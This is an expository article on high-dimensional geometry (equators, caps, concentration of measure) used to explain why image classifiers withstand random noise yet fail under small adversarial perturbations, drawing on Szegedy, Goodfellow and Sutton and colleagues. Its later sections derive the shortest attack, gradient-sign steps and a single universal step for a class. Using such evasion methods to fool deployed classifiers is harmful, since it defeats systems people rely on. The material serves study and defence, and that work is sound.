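# Why points in a high-dimensional ball lie near an equator, withstand random noise and yield to small directed attacks

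## The question and the terms needed to state it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Someone who knows how the program works can usually make it return a wrong label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the prediction by modifying only the input, while keeping it similar to the original by some measure of distance.

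The weakness is puzzling because the same programs tolerate random noise well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The network mislabelled 2% of new digits, and 2.2% when they added random noise of about 0.06 per pixel. When they instead searched for changes of the same average size that would make the network fail, it mislabelled 100%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly.

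One explanation is geometric. In a ball of several thousand dimensions, almost every point lies close to a flat slice through the centre. If the surface where a classifier's answer changes is close and parallel to that slice, a short step in the right direction takes almost any point to a different answer. A random step hardly ever crosses the surface, even if it is much longer.

### Images as points, classifiers as boundaries

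A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. The usual teaching example, in the lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The dimension n of an input is the number of its coordinates. An MNIST digit has n = 784, and a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has n = 196,608. Lengths and angles in such spaces obey the same formulas as on paper, with more terms in each sum.

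A classifier is a rule that gives every point a label, which divides the space into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet. The simplest rule for two classes, the linear classifier, multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and assigns the label "A" if the total w·x + b is zero or more and "B" if it is negative. Its boundary, where the total is exactly zero, is a straight line for n = 2, a plane for n = 3, and in general a flat surface with n − 1 dimensions. The boundary of a deep network can bend, but Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin point out in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes. The flat case is therefore a reasonable first model of what happens close to a single image.

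Suppose a toy image has two pixels, both with brightness 1, and a linear classifier has weights 3 and 4 and constant −5. The total is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the answer is A. The image reaches the boundary when the total falls by 2.

The size of the change needed depends on how one measures it. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. Darkening the first pixel by 0.24 and the second by 0.32 brings the total to exactly zero, and going any further in that direction gives the answer B. The Euclidean norm of this change is √(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.4. No shorter step reaches the boundary, because this one runs perpendicular to it. The maximum norm of the same change is 0.32, but an attacker can reduce it to 2/7, or about 0.286, by darkening both pixels by that amount.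 This also lowers the total by 2, though it raises the Euclidean norm slightly, to 0.404.

For any linear classifier, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the Euclidean norm of the weights (2/5 in the toy case), and the distance in the maximum norm is |w·x + b| divided by the sum of their absolute values (2/7). The symbol ε stands for the Euclidean distance, which is the length of the shortest step that changes the answer. "Length" and "size" mean the Euclidean norm unless stated otherwise.

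In high dimension, the same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates changes by 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The maximum norm of the change is 0.004 and its Euclidean norm is 0.22. An equal change to all n coordinates is √n times larger in the Euclidean norm than in the maximum norm, so figures in the two norms cannot be compared without conversion.

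Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large change in both norms, though the picture looks the same. Some attackers do not care whether people notice the change. Bastounis and colleagues mention printed patches, up to the size of an A4 sheet, that people attach to their clothing to fool automatic systems. A system that resists small perturbations can therefore still be open to other attacks.

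### Random noise and attacks

A perturbation is a change to an input. It counts as random noise if it is drawn without regard to the classifier. One common method draws a step uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input. Another adds an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) number with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. The length of Gaussian noise can vary, but in high dimension it is almost always close to σ√n. An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels, so noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 28. The attacks of Szegedy and colleagues, at about 0.06 per pixel, had lengths of less than 2.

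An attack is a perturbation that someone chooses to change the classifier's answer. NIST distinguishes attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system and can compute the gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. A black-box attacker can perhaps submit inputs and read the answers, with no other information. Such an attacker can still do better than guess, by estimating the gradient from repeated queries or by training a substitute model and attacking that instead.

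Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, set out two standards of stability for a given input and radius. A classifier is stable at that input if no perturbation within the radius changes its answer. It is stable *with confidence υ* if a random perturbation within the radius, drawn from a stated distribution, leaves its answer unchanged with probability at least υ. Because the second standard allows rare exceptions, a classifier can meet it with a confidence of 0.999999 at a radius where it fails the first. Sutton and colleagues call this combination the "paradox of apparent stability".

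There is no contradiction in it. What needs explaining is how the exceptions can be so rare when one of them lies so close.

### Balls, slices and equators

A three-dimensional ball is solid and consists of all the points within a fixed distance, the radius, of its centre. The points at exactly that distance form the surface. A flat slice through the centre cuts the ball in half and meets the surface in a circle, called an equator. The Earth's equator is perpendicular to the axis it spins about, but a ball in general has no preferred axis, so each direction through the centre has its own equator, perpendicular to it.

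These definitions carry over to n dimensions unchanged. The unit ball is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to 1 or less, and on its surface they add up to exactly 1. For the direction of the first coordinate, x₁, the slice is the set of points in the ball with x₁ = 0, and the equator is the part of that slice on the surface. The equatorial band is the set of the ball's points within a small distance t of the slice, and a cap lies beyond it on each side. The slice is a disc in the ordinary ball and, in general, a ball with n − 1 dimensions.

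A drawing on paper misleads because the share of a ball's volume near its equator depends on the number of dimensions. In a flat disc of radius 1, about 13% of the area lies within 0.1 of a given diameter. In a three-dimensional ball of the same radius, about 15% of the volume lies within 0.1 of a given plane through the center. In 3,072 dimensions, the share exceeds 99.9999%. This holds for any direction chosen *before* picking the point at random. Someone who already knows where the point is can choose the axis that runs through it, and the point then lies near a pole of that axis.

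A drawing also makes random noise look more likely to cross a nearby boundary than it is in high dimensions. If a point on paper is at distance 1 from a straight line, about 37% of random steps from a disc of radius 5 around the point end across the line. On paper, then, noise with five times the reach of the shortest attack would soon cross the boundary. But paper has only two perpendicular directions, one towards the line and one along it. A space of 3,072 dimensions has one direction towards a flat boundary and 3,071 along it, all at right angles, so nearly all the length of a random step lies along the boundary.

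### Where the question came from

The phenomenon is older than deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) notes that Biggio and his co-workers also published gradient-based attacks earlier in 2013 than Szegedy's group did.

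Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". To find one, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that gives the image a chosen wrong label and keeps every pixel in its valid range. They could only approximate this minimum, but they found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. They suggested that such examples may occupy "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Random sampling would miss them because each pocket is tiny. They said they did not know how often the pockets occur.

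A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that no such irregularity was necessary. If every coordinate of an input changes by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, all the effects on a linear classifier's total add together. With n = 3,072, an average weight of size 0.1 and a change of 1/255 per coordinate, the total moves by 3,072 × 0.1 / 255, or about 1.2. If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical movement is √n times smaller, about 0.02. They tested the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, with signs chosen according to the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. This change is visible, unlike those of 2013, but the classifier had no hidden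 layers, so depth cannot be the cause.

The argument is less certain for deep networks. Its central assumption is that an image and its attacked version lie in a region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the network was more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. This result doesn't affect the arithmetic for linear classifiers, but it weakens the claim that deep networks fail because they behave like linear classifiers.

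Sutton and colleagues (*Neural Networks*, 2024) brought the equator into the comparison between noise and attacks. They modelled two classes as high-dimensional balls with centres a short distance apart and put a flat boundary halfway between them. Most points in each ball lie near the equator parallel to the boundary, so they are about as far from the boundary as the ball's centre is. From this arrangement they derived that the classifier is accurate, that a short attack exists for almost every point, and that random noise rarely causes errors, which earlier work had mostly explained separately. The arrangement also needs no pockets of the other label, since that label covers half of the space and random steps still almost never reach it.

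Suppose an inspector tests a classifier by adding random noise to an image 2,000 times, and the label never changes. The inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of such perturbations would change it. But Bastounis and colleagues write that purely random stress tests are not sufficient, and an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. The question is how much the inspector has learned about the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

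## Computing where the points of a high-dimensional ball lie

A point's distance from a flat boundary depends on its height, meaning its distance from the parallel slice through the centre of the ball. In a high-dimensional ball of radius 1, a random point almost always has a height close to 0 and lies at a distance close to 1 from the centre. Each fact takes a few lines of school geometry to derive. An exact formula for the distribution of heights also gives the share of points in a band of any width.

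### The share near the surface

Doubling the side of a square multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by 8. In n dimensions, scaling a shape by a factor r multiplies its volume by rⁿ, because each of the n perpendicular directions contributes one factor of r. The part of the unit ball within distance r of the centre is a copy of the whole ball scaled by r, so it contains a fraction rⁿ of the ball's volume.

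In a ball of radius 1, the outer shell of thickness 0.001 holds about 0.3% of the volume when n = 3 and 95.4% when n = 3,072. Half of all points in the 3,072-dimensional ball lie further than 0.99977 from the centre. Klartag (2025) states in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* that for any n of 2 or more, at least half of the volume lies within 1/n of the surface. The share in that shell falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as n grows.

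As Klartag points out, this argument works for any body that contains the whole line segment from the centre to each of its points, including a cube.

### The share near a slice

Let x₁ be the coordinate along a fixed direction. The cap beyond height t consists of the ball's points with x₁ greater than t. To bound its volume, we place a second ball of radius √(1 − t²) with its centre on the axis at height t. The cap fits inside the upper half of this smaller ball.

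We can check this for any point of the cap, at height t + s and distance d from the axis. Since the point belongs to the unit ball, (t + s)² + d² is at most 1. Its squared distance from the new centre is s² + d², which is at most s² + 1 − (t + s)² = 1 − t² − 2ts. Since s and t are positive, this is less than 1 − t², so the point lies inside the smaller ball and above its centre. By the scaling rule, half of the smaller ball has ½(1 − t²)^(n/2) of the unit ball's volume, so the cap has at most that fraction. The two caps together hold at most (1 − t²)^(n/2), and the equatorial band between them holds at least 1 − (1 − t²)^(n/2).

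Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, gives a similar argument for the surface of the ball. He joins the cap to the centre to form a cone, and encloses the cone in a ball of radius √(1 − t²). He then replaces the resulting bound, (1 − t²)^(n/2), with the slightly larger e^(−nt²/2), which is easier to read. This bound depends only on nt², so when the dimension quadruples, a band half as wide has the same guarantee.

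For t = 0.05 and n = 3,072, the two caps hold at most 0.9975^1,536, or about 2.1%, of the volume, so at least 97.9% of the points are in the band. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528, so the caps hold less than one part in 10^81. At n = 3, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about 0.4% for the share of points in the band, which is too weak to be useful.

### The exact distribution of one coordinate

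The cap bound is inexact because the half-ball is larger than the cap inside it. Cutting the ball at height t gives an exact answer. By Pythagoras' theorem, the cross-section is a ball with n − 1 dimensions and radius √(1 − t²). Its volume, and therefore the probability density of the coordinate x₁ at t, is proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−1)/2). The share of points between two heights is the area under the density curve between them, divided by the area under the whole curve.

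In three dimensions, one can do the integral by hand. The density is ¾(1 − t²), and the band within t of the slice holds (3t − t³)/2 of the ball, which is 7.5% for t = 0.05. For the same t and n = 3,072, the exact calculation gives about 99.4%. The caps hold the remaining 0.56%, roughly a quarter of the cap bound.

| Dimension n | Share within 0.001 of the surface | Typical height (root mean square) | Exact share within 0.05 of a slice | Share guaranteed by the cap bound |
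|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.447 | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 784 | 54.4% | 0.036 | 83.9% | 62.5% |
| 3,072 | 95.4% | 0.018 | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| 150,528 | over 99.9999% | 0.0026 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The typical height in the table is 1/√(n + 2), the standard deviation of x₁. There is a shorter way to find it than integrating the density. Klartag shows that if you delete two coordinates of a random point on the surface of the unit ball in n + 2 dimensions, the remaining n coordinates are those of a uniformly random point inside the n-dimensional ball. (Archimedes knew the case of an ordinary sphere, where deleting two of the three coordinates leaves a height that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.) On the surface in n + 2 dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, 1/(n + 2). Since the average of x₁ is 0, its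 variance is 1/(n + 2).

The average square is enough to prove a crude version of the equator result. Bastounis and colleagues do this on the sphere with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can exceed a multiple of its average. For n = 3,072, this shows that at most 13% of points lie more than 0.05 from the slice. The cap bound lowers that limit to 2.1%, and the exact density gives a share of 0.56%. The crude argument uses no geometry beyond the sum of squares, but its bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, while the true share falls exponentially.

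The deleted coordinates also explain why large heights are so rare. If a point on the surface in n + 2 dimensions has a first coordinate of size t or more, deleting that coordinate and any one other leaves n coordinates whose squares add up to at most 1 − t². Those n coordinates are themselves a uniformly random point in an n-dimensional ball, so the scaling rule puts the chance of such a short length at (1 − t²)^(n/2), which is exactly the bound for the two caps. One coordinate can be large only if the others are together shorter than usual, and such short points are very rare in a high-dimensional ball. Klartag credits this argument to Afonso Bandeira. It derives the result about slices from the result about the surface, although the two at first seem to conflict.

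For large n, the density of x₁ is close to a Gaussian curve. The rescaled height s = √n·x₁ has a density proportional to (1 − s²/n)^((n−1)/2), which tends to e^(−s²/2) as n grows. Klartag proves that the two curves differ by at most a constant divided by n at every point. For n = 3,072, x₁ is therefore approximately normal with standard deviation 0.018. A height of 0.05 is 2.77 standard deviations, so about 0.56% of the points lie farther than that from the equator, on either side.

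The Gaussian approximation is less reliable for very rare events, because a tiny absolute error can still be large relative to a tiny probability. At a height of 0.3 and n = 3,072, the Gaussian density is about 650 times too high, and beyond a height of 1 it is still positive even though the ball has no points there. The exact density should be used to calculate the chance of a one-in-a-billion event.

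Ball presents the same limit for a ball of volume 1 instead of radius 1. The radius then grows with the dimension, roughly as √(n/(2πe)), and is about 13.4 for n = 3,072. The standard deviation of a coordinate, however, approaches 1/√(2πe), or about 0.24. In high dimensions, about 96% of the volume lies within ½ of any given slice through the centre, even when the ball extends more than 13 units to either side.

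Physicists encountered this distribution before geometers took an interest in it. Klartag reports that Diaconis and Freedman looked for it in Poincaré's writings without success, and found it in a 1914 book by Borel on the kinetic theory of gases. Fixing the total energy of a gas fixes the sum of the squares of its molecules' velocities, so the list of all those velocities is a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Any one component of velocity then has a nearly Gaussian distribution.

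### Why the points do not gather at the centre

By the scaling rule, almost none of the points lie close to the centre. This seems to conflict with the points lying close to every slice, since all the slices pass through the centre. Ball raises this puzzle in his first lecture as a warning about low-dimensional intuition.

A point can be far from the centre of the ball yet close to every slice through the centre perpendicular to a coordinate axis. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.018, which is the point's distance from the corresponding slice. The squares of the 3,072 coordinates average about 1/3,072, so they add up to about 1, and the point's distance from the centre is also about 1.

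However, a point at distance 0.999 from the centre cannot be close to every slice, because its height is 0.999 along the line from the centre through the point itself. The only points within 0.1 of every slice are in the ball of radius 0.1, which holds 0.1^3,072 of the volume. The direction therefore has to be chosen before the point, because anyone who sees the point first can pick a slice that is far from it.

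By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. For n = 3,072 and t = 0.1, the cap bound implies that a random point has at most a 1 in 5 million chance of lying further than 0.1 from any given slice. If 10,000 directions are fixed in advance, in any arrangement, the chance that the point lies further than 0.1 from at least one of their slices is at most 0.2%. At least 99.8% of the points therefore lie within 0.1 of all 10,000 slices.

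Those 10,000 slices can include the 3,072 that are perpendicular to the coordinate axes. The points within 0.1 of all 3,072 slices form a cube of side 0.2, centred in the ball. Its corners are 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, from the centre, far outside the ball. The cube contains more than 99.9% of the ball's volume, including nearly all of the shell near the surface.

The union bound stops being useful if the list of directions is long enough, but the list has to be very long. Ball considers how many caps are needed to cover the whole surface. Each cap beyond height t takes up at most e^(−nt²/2) of the surface, so covering it takes at least e^(nt²/2) caps. With t = 0.1, that is at least 4.7 million caps for n = 3,072 and more than 10^326 for n = 150,528. With fewer directions than that, some points of the surface have a height below 0.1 in every one of them.

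The result can usually be applied to new images given to a classifier, because training fixes the boundary before they arrive. It may not apply to the training images, because they helped determine where the boundary lies.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Suppose two points are drawn independently at random from the surface of a high-dimensional unit ball. The second almost certainly lies close to the slice perpendicular to the first, because the first point's direction can be treated as fixed before the second is drawn. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and for unit vectors it equals the cosine of the angle between them. *Efficiently sampling vectors and coordinates from the n-sphere and n-ball* (Voelker, Gosmann and Stewart, 2017) gives the exact result that the dot product of two independent random unit vectors has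 the same distribution as a single coordinate of one of them.

For n = 3,072, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.018, so the angle typically differs from a right angle by about one degree. In 99.4% of pairs, the angle is between 87.1 and 92.9 degrees and the two points are between 1.38 and 1.45 apart, close to the √2 that separates the ends of two perpendicular unit vectors.

A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for only 3,072 directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and choosing directions at random is enough to find them. A thousand random unit vectors form 499,500 pairs, and by the union bound, there is at least a 90% chance that every pair is within 5.8 degrees of perpendicular.

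The same holds for a random step and the direction that leads straight towards a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical random step moves about 1.8% of its length in that direction.

### Checking the figures by simulation

A reader with a computer can test all this in a few lines of code. Drawing points from a cube and discarding those outside the ball works in three dimensions, where about half of them survive. In 20 dimensions only about 1 in 40 million does. Voelker and colleagues set out a method that wastes nothing:

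1. Draw n independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Divide them all by their Euclidean norm. The result is a uniformly random point on the surface.
3. Draw a number c uniformly between 0 and 1 and multiply every coordinate by c^(1/n).

The first two steps are Muller's method, which *A simple algorithm for uniform sampling on the surface of a hypersphere* (2022) describes as the easiest and most efficient in current use. They work because the density of a Gaussian vector depends only on its length, so all directions are equally likely, and dividing by the length leaves only the direction. The third step sets the distance from the centre. A share rⁿ of the ball lies within distance r, so the nth power of the distance must be uniform between 0 and 1, and the distance is therefore the nth root of a uniform number. A common mistake is to multiply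 by c instead of c^(1/n), which makes all distances from the centre equally likely and puts half of the points within 0.5 of it, where a uniform distribution over the ball would put practically none.

Voelker and colleagues also sample points by deleting two coordinates. They draw n + 2 Gaussian numbers, divide them by their norm, and discard any two. This replaces the third step, and comparing the two methods is a good test of the code.

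With 10,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, about 460 should lie within 0.999 of the centre, and about 56 should have a first coordinate larger than 0.05 in absolute value. The second count varies from run to run, mostly between 40 and 70. Almost no run should contain a point with a first coordinate beyond 0.1. In three dimensions, about 9,250 of the 10,000 points would fall outside the 0.05 band. Dividing the first point by its length gives a direction chosen after the points are drawn. Along that direction, the first point has a height of nearly 1, while the other 9,999 are still close to 0.

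### The sphere, the Gaussian and the cube

Some theorems about classifiers assume that data follow a distribution other than the ball. Most of what holds for the ball also holds for these distributions, with small changes.

On the sphere, the surface of the ball, every point is at distance 1 from the centre, so there is no shell. Dropping two coordinates from a sphere in n + 2 dimensions gives the n-dimensional ball, so the formulas for the sphere are those for the ball with n replaced by n − 2. The density of a coordinate is proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2), its variance is 1/n, and the share of points more than t from a slice is at most (1 − t²)^((n−2)/2). At n = 3,072 these figures are practically indistinguishable from those for the ball.

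For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the height above any slice is exactly Gaussian in every dimension. As with Gaussian noise, the points' distances from the centre are close to √n, or 55.4 for n = 3,072. According to Ball, almost all the points lie in a shell about 1 thick. The density is highest at the centre, but almost no points lie near it because there is so little volume there.

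If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube of side 1. By the scaling rule, for n = 3,072, a copy of the cube shrunk by a factor of 0.999 towards its centre contains 4.6% of the volume, so 95.4% of random points have at least one coordinate within 0.0005 of its limit. Their distances from the centre concentrate around √(n/12), which is 16. A set of UMass lecture slides describes almost all the volume as lying in the corners. Most points are indeed far outside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which has a radius of 0.5, but they are closer to the centre than the corner points, which are 27.7 away. According to Klartag, distances between pairs of points also concentrate, around √(n/6), or 22.6.

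Random points in the cube also lie close to any fixed slice through its centre. Ball shows that the chance of a point being further than t from the slice is at most 2e^(−6t²), which is 0.5% for t = 1. A distance of 1 is small compared with the points' distance from the centre, which is about 16.

Unlike in the ball, the distribution of heights in the cube depends on the direction. Along a coordinate axis, the height is spread evenly between −½ and ½, while along the main diagonal it is very nearly Gaussian. For a direction of length 1, Klartag bounds the departure from a Gaussian by a constant times the sum of the fourth powers of the direction's coordinates. This sum is 1 for a coordinate axis, which makes the bound too weak to be useful, but for a random direction it averages 3/(n + 2), or about 0.001 in 3,072 dimensions. Heights are therefore close to Gaussian in most directions, as they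 are in the ball, and the exceptions are directions that depend mainly on a few pixels.

In all four distributions, the typical height above a slice divided by the typical distance from the centre is about 1/√n, which is about 1/55 at n = 3,072. This is because the variance is the same in every direction, so each direction contributes 1/n of the average squared distance from the centre. If a distribution stretches much further in some directions than in others, its points can be far from the slices perpendicular to the long directions. Roundness or independence also makes the share of points unusually far from a slice fall off exponentially.

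### From flat slices to any set

Concentration of measure extends the earlier results about bands around flat slices to dividing surfaces of any shape. Suppose a set, however irregular, covers at least half of the sphere. If we add every point within a margin ε of it, the enlarged set covers at least 1 − e^(−nε²/2) of the sphere, by Ball's bound. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, this is 97.8%.

An isoperimetric inequality that Paul Lévy proved extends the result from slices to arbitrary sets. Among sets that cover half of the sphere, a half-sphere grows least when all points within a given distance of the set are added. The enlarged half-sphere leaves out only a cap of known size, so any other set that covers half of the sphere leaves out no more than that when enlarged by the same distance. If a set covers between a tenth and nine tenths of the sphere, most of the sphere lies within a distance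 of order 1/√n of the set's edge, which Klartag calls a "non-linear equator".

There is an equivalent statement about functions. A function on the sphere is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. Height is one example, and distance to a fixed set is another. Let M be the function's median, a value it exceeds on at most half of the sphere and falls below on at most half. The function differs from M by more than ε on at most a fraction 2e^(−nε²/2) of the sphere. Ball calls such a function "practically constant". Its values at opposite points can differ by as much as 2, but in 3,072 dimensions it is within 0.05 of its median on more than 95% of the sphere.

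Milman's *Spaces of Large Dimension; Some Counter-Intuitive Results* dates Lévy's observation to 1922, but it became a general method only half a century later. Ledoux's *The concentration of measure phenomenon* puts the method's "real birth" in the early 1970s, when Milman found a new proof of a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. Pestov's *MM-Spaces and Group Actions* (2001) names three founding works: the second edition of Lévy's book, Milman's proof, and a later paper by Gromov and Milman that set up a general framework.

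By Dvoretzky's theorem, every symmetric convex body of high dimension has slices of fairly high dimension that are almost perfectly round. Ball's introduction, based on lectures in Berkeley in 1996, explains Milman's proof. Milman first stretches the body so that a measure of its width is a 1-Lipschitz function on the sphere, and so nearly constant except on a tiny part. He then picks a slice at random and checks the function in a finite list of directions within it. An exception is very unlikely in any one direction, and the union bound extends this to the whole list, as it did for the 10,000 slices. If the directions are close enough together, the function cannot change much between them, so a slice with no exceptions must be nearly round. The method finds round slices with a dimension proportional to the logarithm of n, the dimension of the body, and for some bodies, including the cube,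 no method can do better.

Concentration also occurs in spaces that are not round. To compare spaces, Milman defines a concentration function. For each margin ε, its value is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than ε away from a set holding at least half of the probability. In one of his examples, the points are all the orders of n objects, and the distance between two orders is the share of positions in which they differ. The function is then at most e^(−ε²n/64). For 100,000 objects, this means that, given any half of the orders, all but about 2 in 10 million of all the orders differ from some order in that half in at most 10% of positions. Milman describes such results as extending the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent quantities is nearly constant. Here the quantities need not be independent, and any function that changes slowly enough can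 replace the average.

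## Building a classifier on two balls and finding its smallest attack

In the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, each ball has radius 1 and the centres are 2ε apart. A fair coin toss determines the ball, and a data point is drawn at random from inside it. The classifier's task is to identify which ball the point came from.

Ball 0 is centred at −ε on the first coordinate axis and ball 1 at +ε. The classifier outputs 0 if x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise. Its boundary is the flat surface x₁ = 0, which is a distance ε from each centre.

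For ε = 0.05, the centres are only 0.1 apart while each ball is 2 wide, so the two balls look almost like a single disc in a drawing. They share 92.5% of their volume in three dimensions but 0.56% in 3,072 dimensions. The shared region consists of two caps, one from each ball, where that ball crosses the boundary.

### The condition on the data

Sutton and colleagues allow the points to be distributed non-uniformly, as long as the probability density inside a ball is nowhere more than A times the uniform density. A = 1 is the uniform case, and A = 2 allows, for example, a class spread evenly over half of its ball. A region that holds a share v of the ball's volume then holds at most A·v of the probability, so an upper bound on volume share, multiplied by A, is an upper bound on probability.

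A can be large. Suppose seven of the 3,072 coordinates, measured from the ball's centre, are never negative for images of a certain class. The class then fills 1/128 of its ball, so A is 128. Each additional coordinate restricted this way doubles A.

### How often the classifier is right

A point of ball 0 gets the wrong label only if it lies in the cap beyond height ε, on the side facing ball 1. That cap has at most ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2) of the ball's volume, by the cap bound. The error rate is therefore at most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2), which is Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 4.

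For ε = 0.05, n = 3,072 and A = 1, the bound is 1.1%. The true error rate is about 0.28%, whether computed from the exact density or the Gaussian approximation. At n = 10,000 the bound is about 2 in a million, and Sutton and colleagues found practically no errors when they simulated 10,000 points in that dimension.

No other rule could do better on uniform data. A point in the region that the balls share is equally likely to come from either ball, so any classifier gets half of those points wrong on average. The region holds 0.56% of all points, so the average error rate is at least 0.28%.

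With A = 128, the theorem guarantees nothing at n = 3,072, because the bound passes 100% when A reaches about 94. Yet if x₁ is not among the seven restricted coordinates, the classifier is just as accurate as before, since by symmetry, restricting the signs of other coordinates doesn't change the distribution of x₁. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary. In higher dimensions, it takes more of these restrictions to make the guarantee empty, with 273 needed at n = 150,528.

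### How close the points are to the boundary

To change a point's label from 0 to 1, an attacker has to raise x₁ to zero. A step of length δ is enough for every point of ball 0 except those in the cap on the far side, more than δ − ε behind the centre. Theorem 5 applies the cap bound to this second cap. It shows that a step of length δ or less can give the wrong label to a share of at least 1 − ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) of the points, counting the few that are already on the wrong side. For δ = 0.1, this lower bound is 98.9% and the actual share is 99.7%.

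For uniform data, the distances to the boundary are approximately normal, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.018. Half of the points are less than 0.05 from the boundary, and 95% are between 0.015 and 0.085 from it. At n = 150,528, 95% of them are between 0.045 and 0.055 from it. Two random points in the same ball are about 1.41 apart, which is 28 times the typical distance to the boundary.

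A classifier is usually less accurate when points lie close to its boundary, but in high dimensions it can be accurate even then. In three dimensions, an error rate of 0.28% requires an ε of about 0.94, so the balls barely overlap and a typical point is almost a full radius from the boundary. The same error rate requires an ε of only 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions and 0.007 in 150,528. Measuring accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, because the error rate depends on ε√n rather than on ε itself.

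### Why the gradient gives the best direction

The shortest step from ball 0 across the boundary is along the first axis. An attacker who does not know where the boundary lies can find this direction from the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the true label, and training reduces it.

The classifier's output jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves no useful gradient, so Sutton and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth rising curve, as real networks do. The output is then σ(x₁), where σ climbs from near 0 to near 1 and passes ½ at the boundary. (Their formula subtracts ½ from x₁, which doesn't fit a boundary at x₁ = 0, but the constant doesn't change the gradient's direction.) The output depends only on x₁, so only the first entry of the gradient is non-zero. The loss rises with x₁ for a point labelled 0 and falls with x₁ for a point labelled 1, so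 following the gradient uphill moves either point straight towards the boundary. This is Theorem 7, which holds for any differentiable loss that increases with the error. The attacker then searches along that line to find the length of the step.

The fast gradient sign method, the best-known gradient attack, is the sign-based attack of Goodfellow and colleagues with the gradient in place of the weights. Its step is as short as the shortest attack when the model's first axis coincides with one pixel, but about 25% longer in the Euclidean norm when the boundary faces a random direction relative to the pixels.

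Theorem 7 depends on the boundary being flat. The gradient at an image describes the output only near that image, so if the boundary curves, its nearest point can lie in a direction other than the gradient's.

### One step for a whole class

The best attack direction is the same for all points of ball 0, so an attacker can compute one step and add it to every image of the class. To show how long the step must be, the table lists the share of ball 0 that the classifier labels 1 after a fixed step along the first axis, for ε = 0.05 and uniform data.

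| Length of the step | n = 3 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | 0.28% | practically 0% |
| 0.04 | 49.3% | 29% | 0.005% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 50.7% | 71% | 99.995% |
| 0.10 | 53.7% | 99.7% | practically 100% |

In three dimensions, the classifier is already nearly useless, and a step of this size makes little difference. In 150,528 dimensions, the classifier gets almost every point in this class right after a step of 0.04 and almost every point wrong after a step of 0.06.

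Theorem 8 covers every perturbation, including those that run mostly sideways. Draw two points x and z independently from the same class, and consider all the perturbations that push z past the boundary by more than a margin γ. The theorem bounds from below the probability that every one of them also gives x the wrong label:

(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²

The proof compares how far x and z are from a flat boundary. A perturbation that moves z more than γ past the boundary also moves x past it, unless x started more than γ further back than z. x can't start that far back if z is less than γ/2 ahead of the centre and x is less than γ/2 behind it. Each condition fails only when its point lies in a cap, and since the points are independent, the probability that both conditions hold is the product of their separate probabilities.

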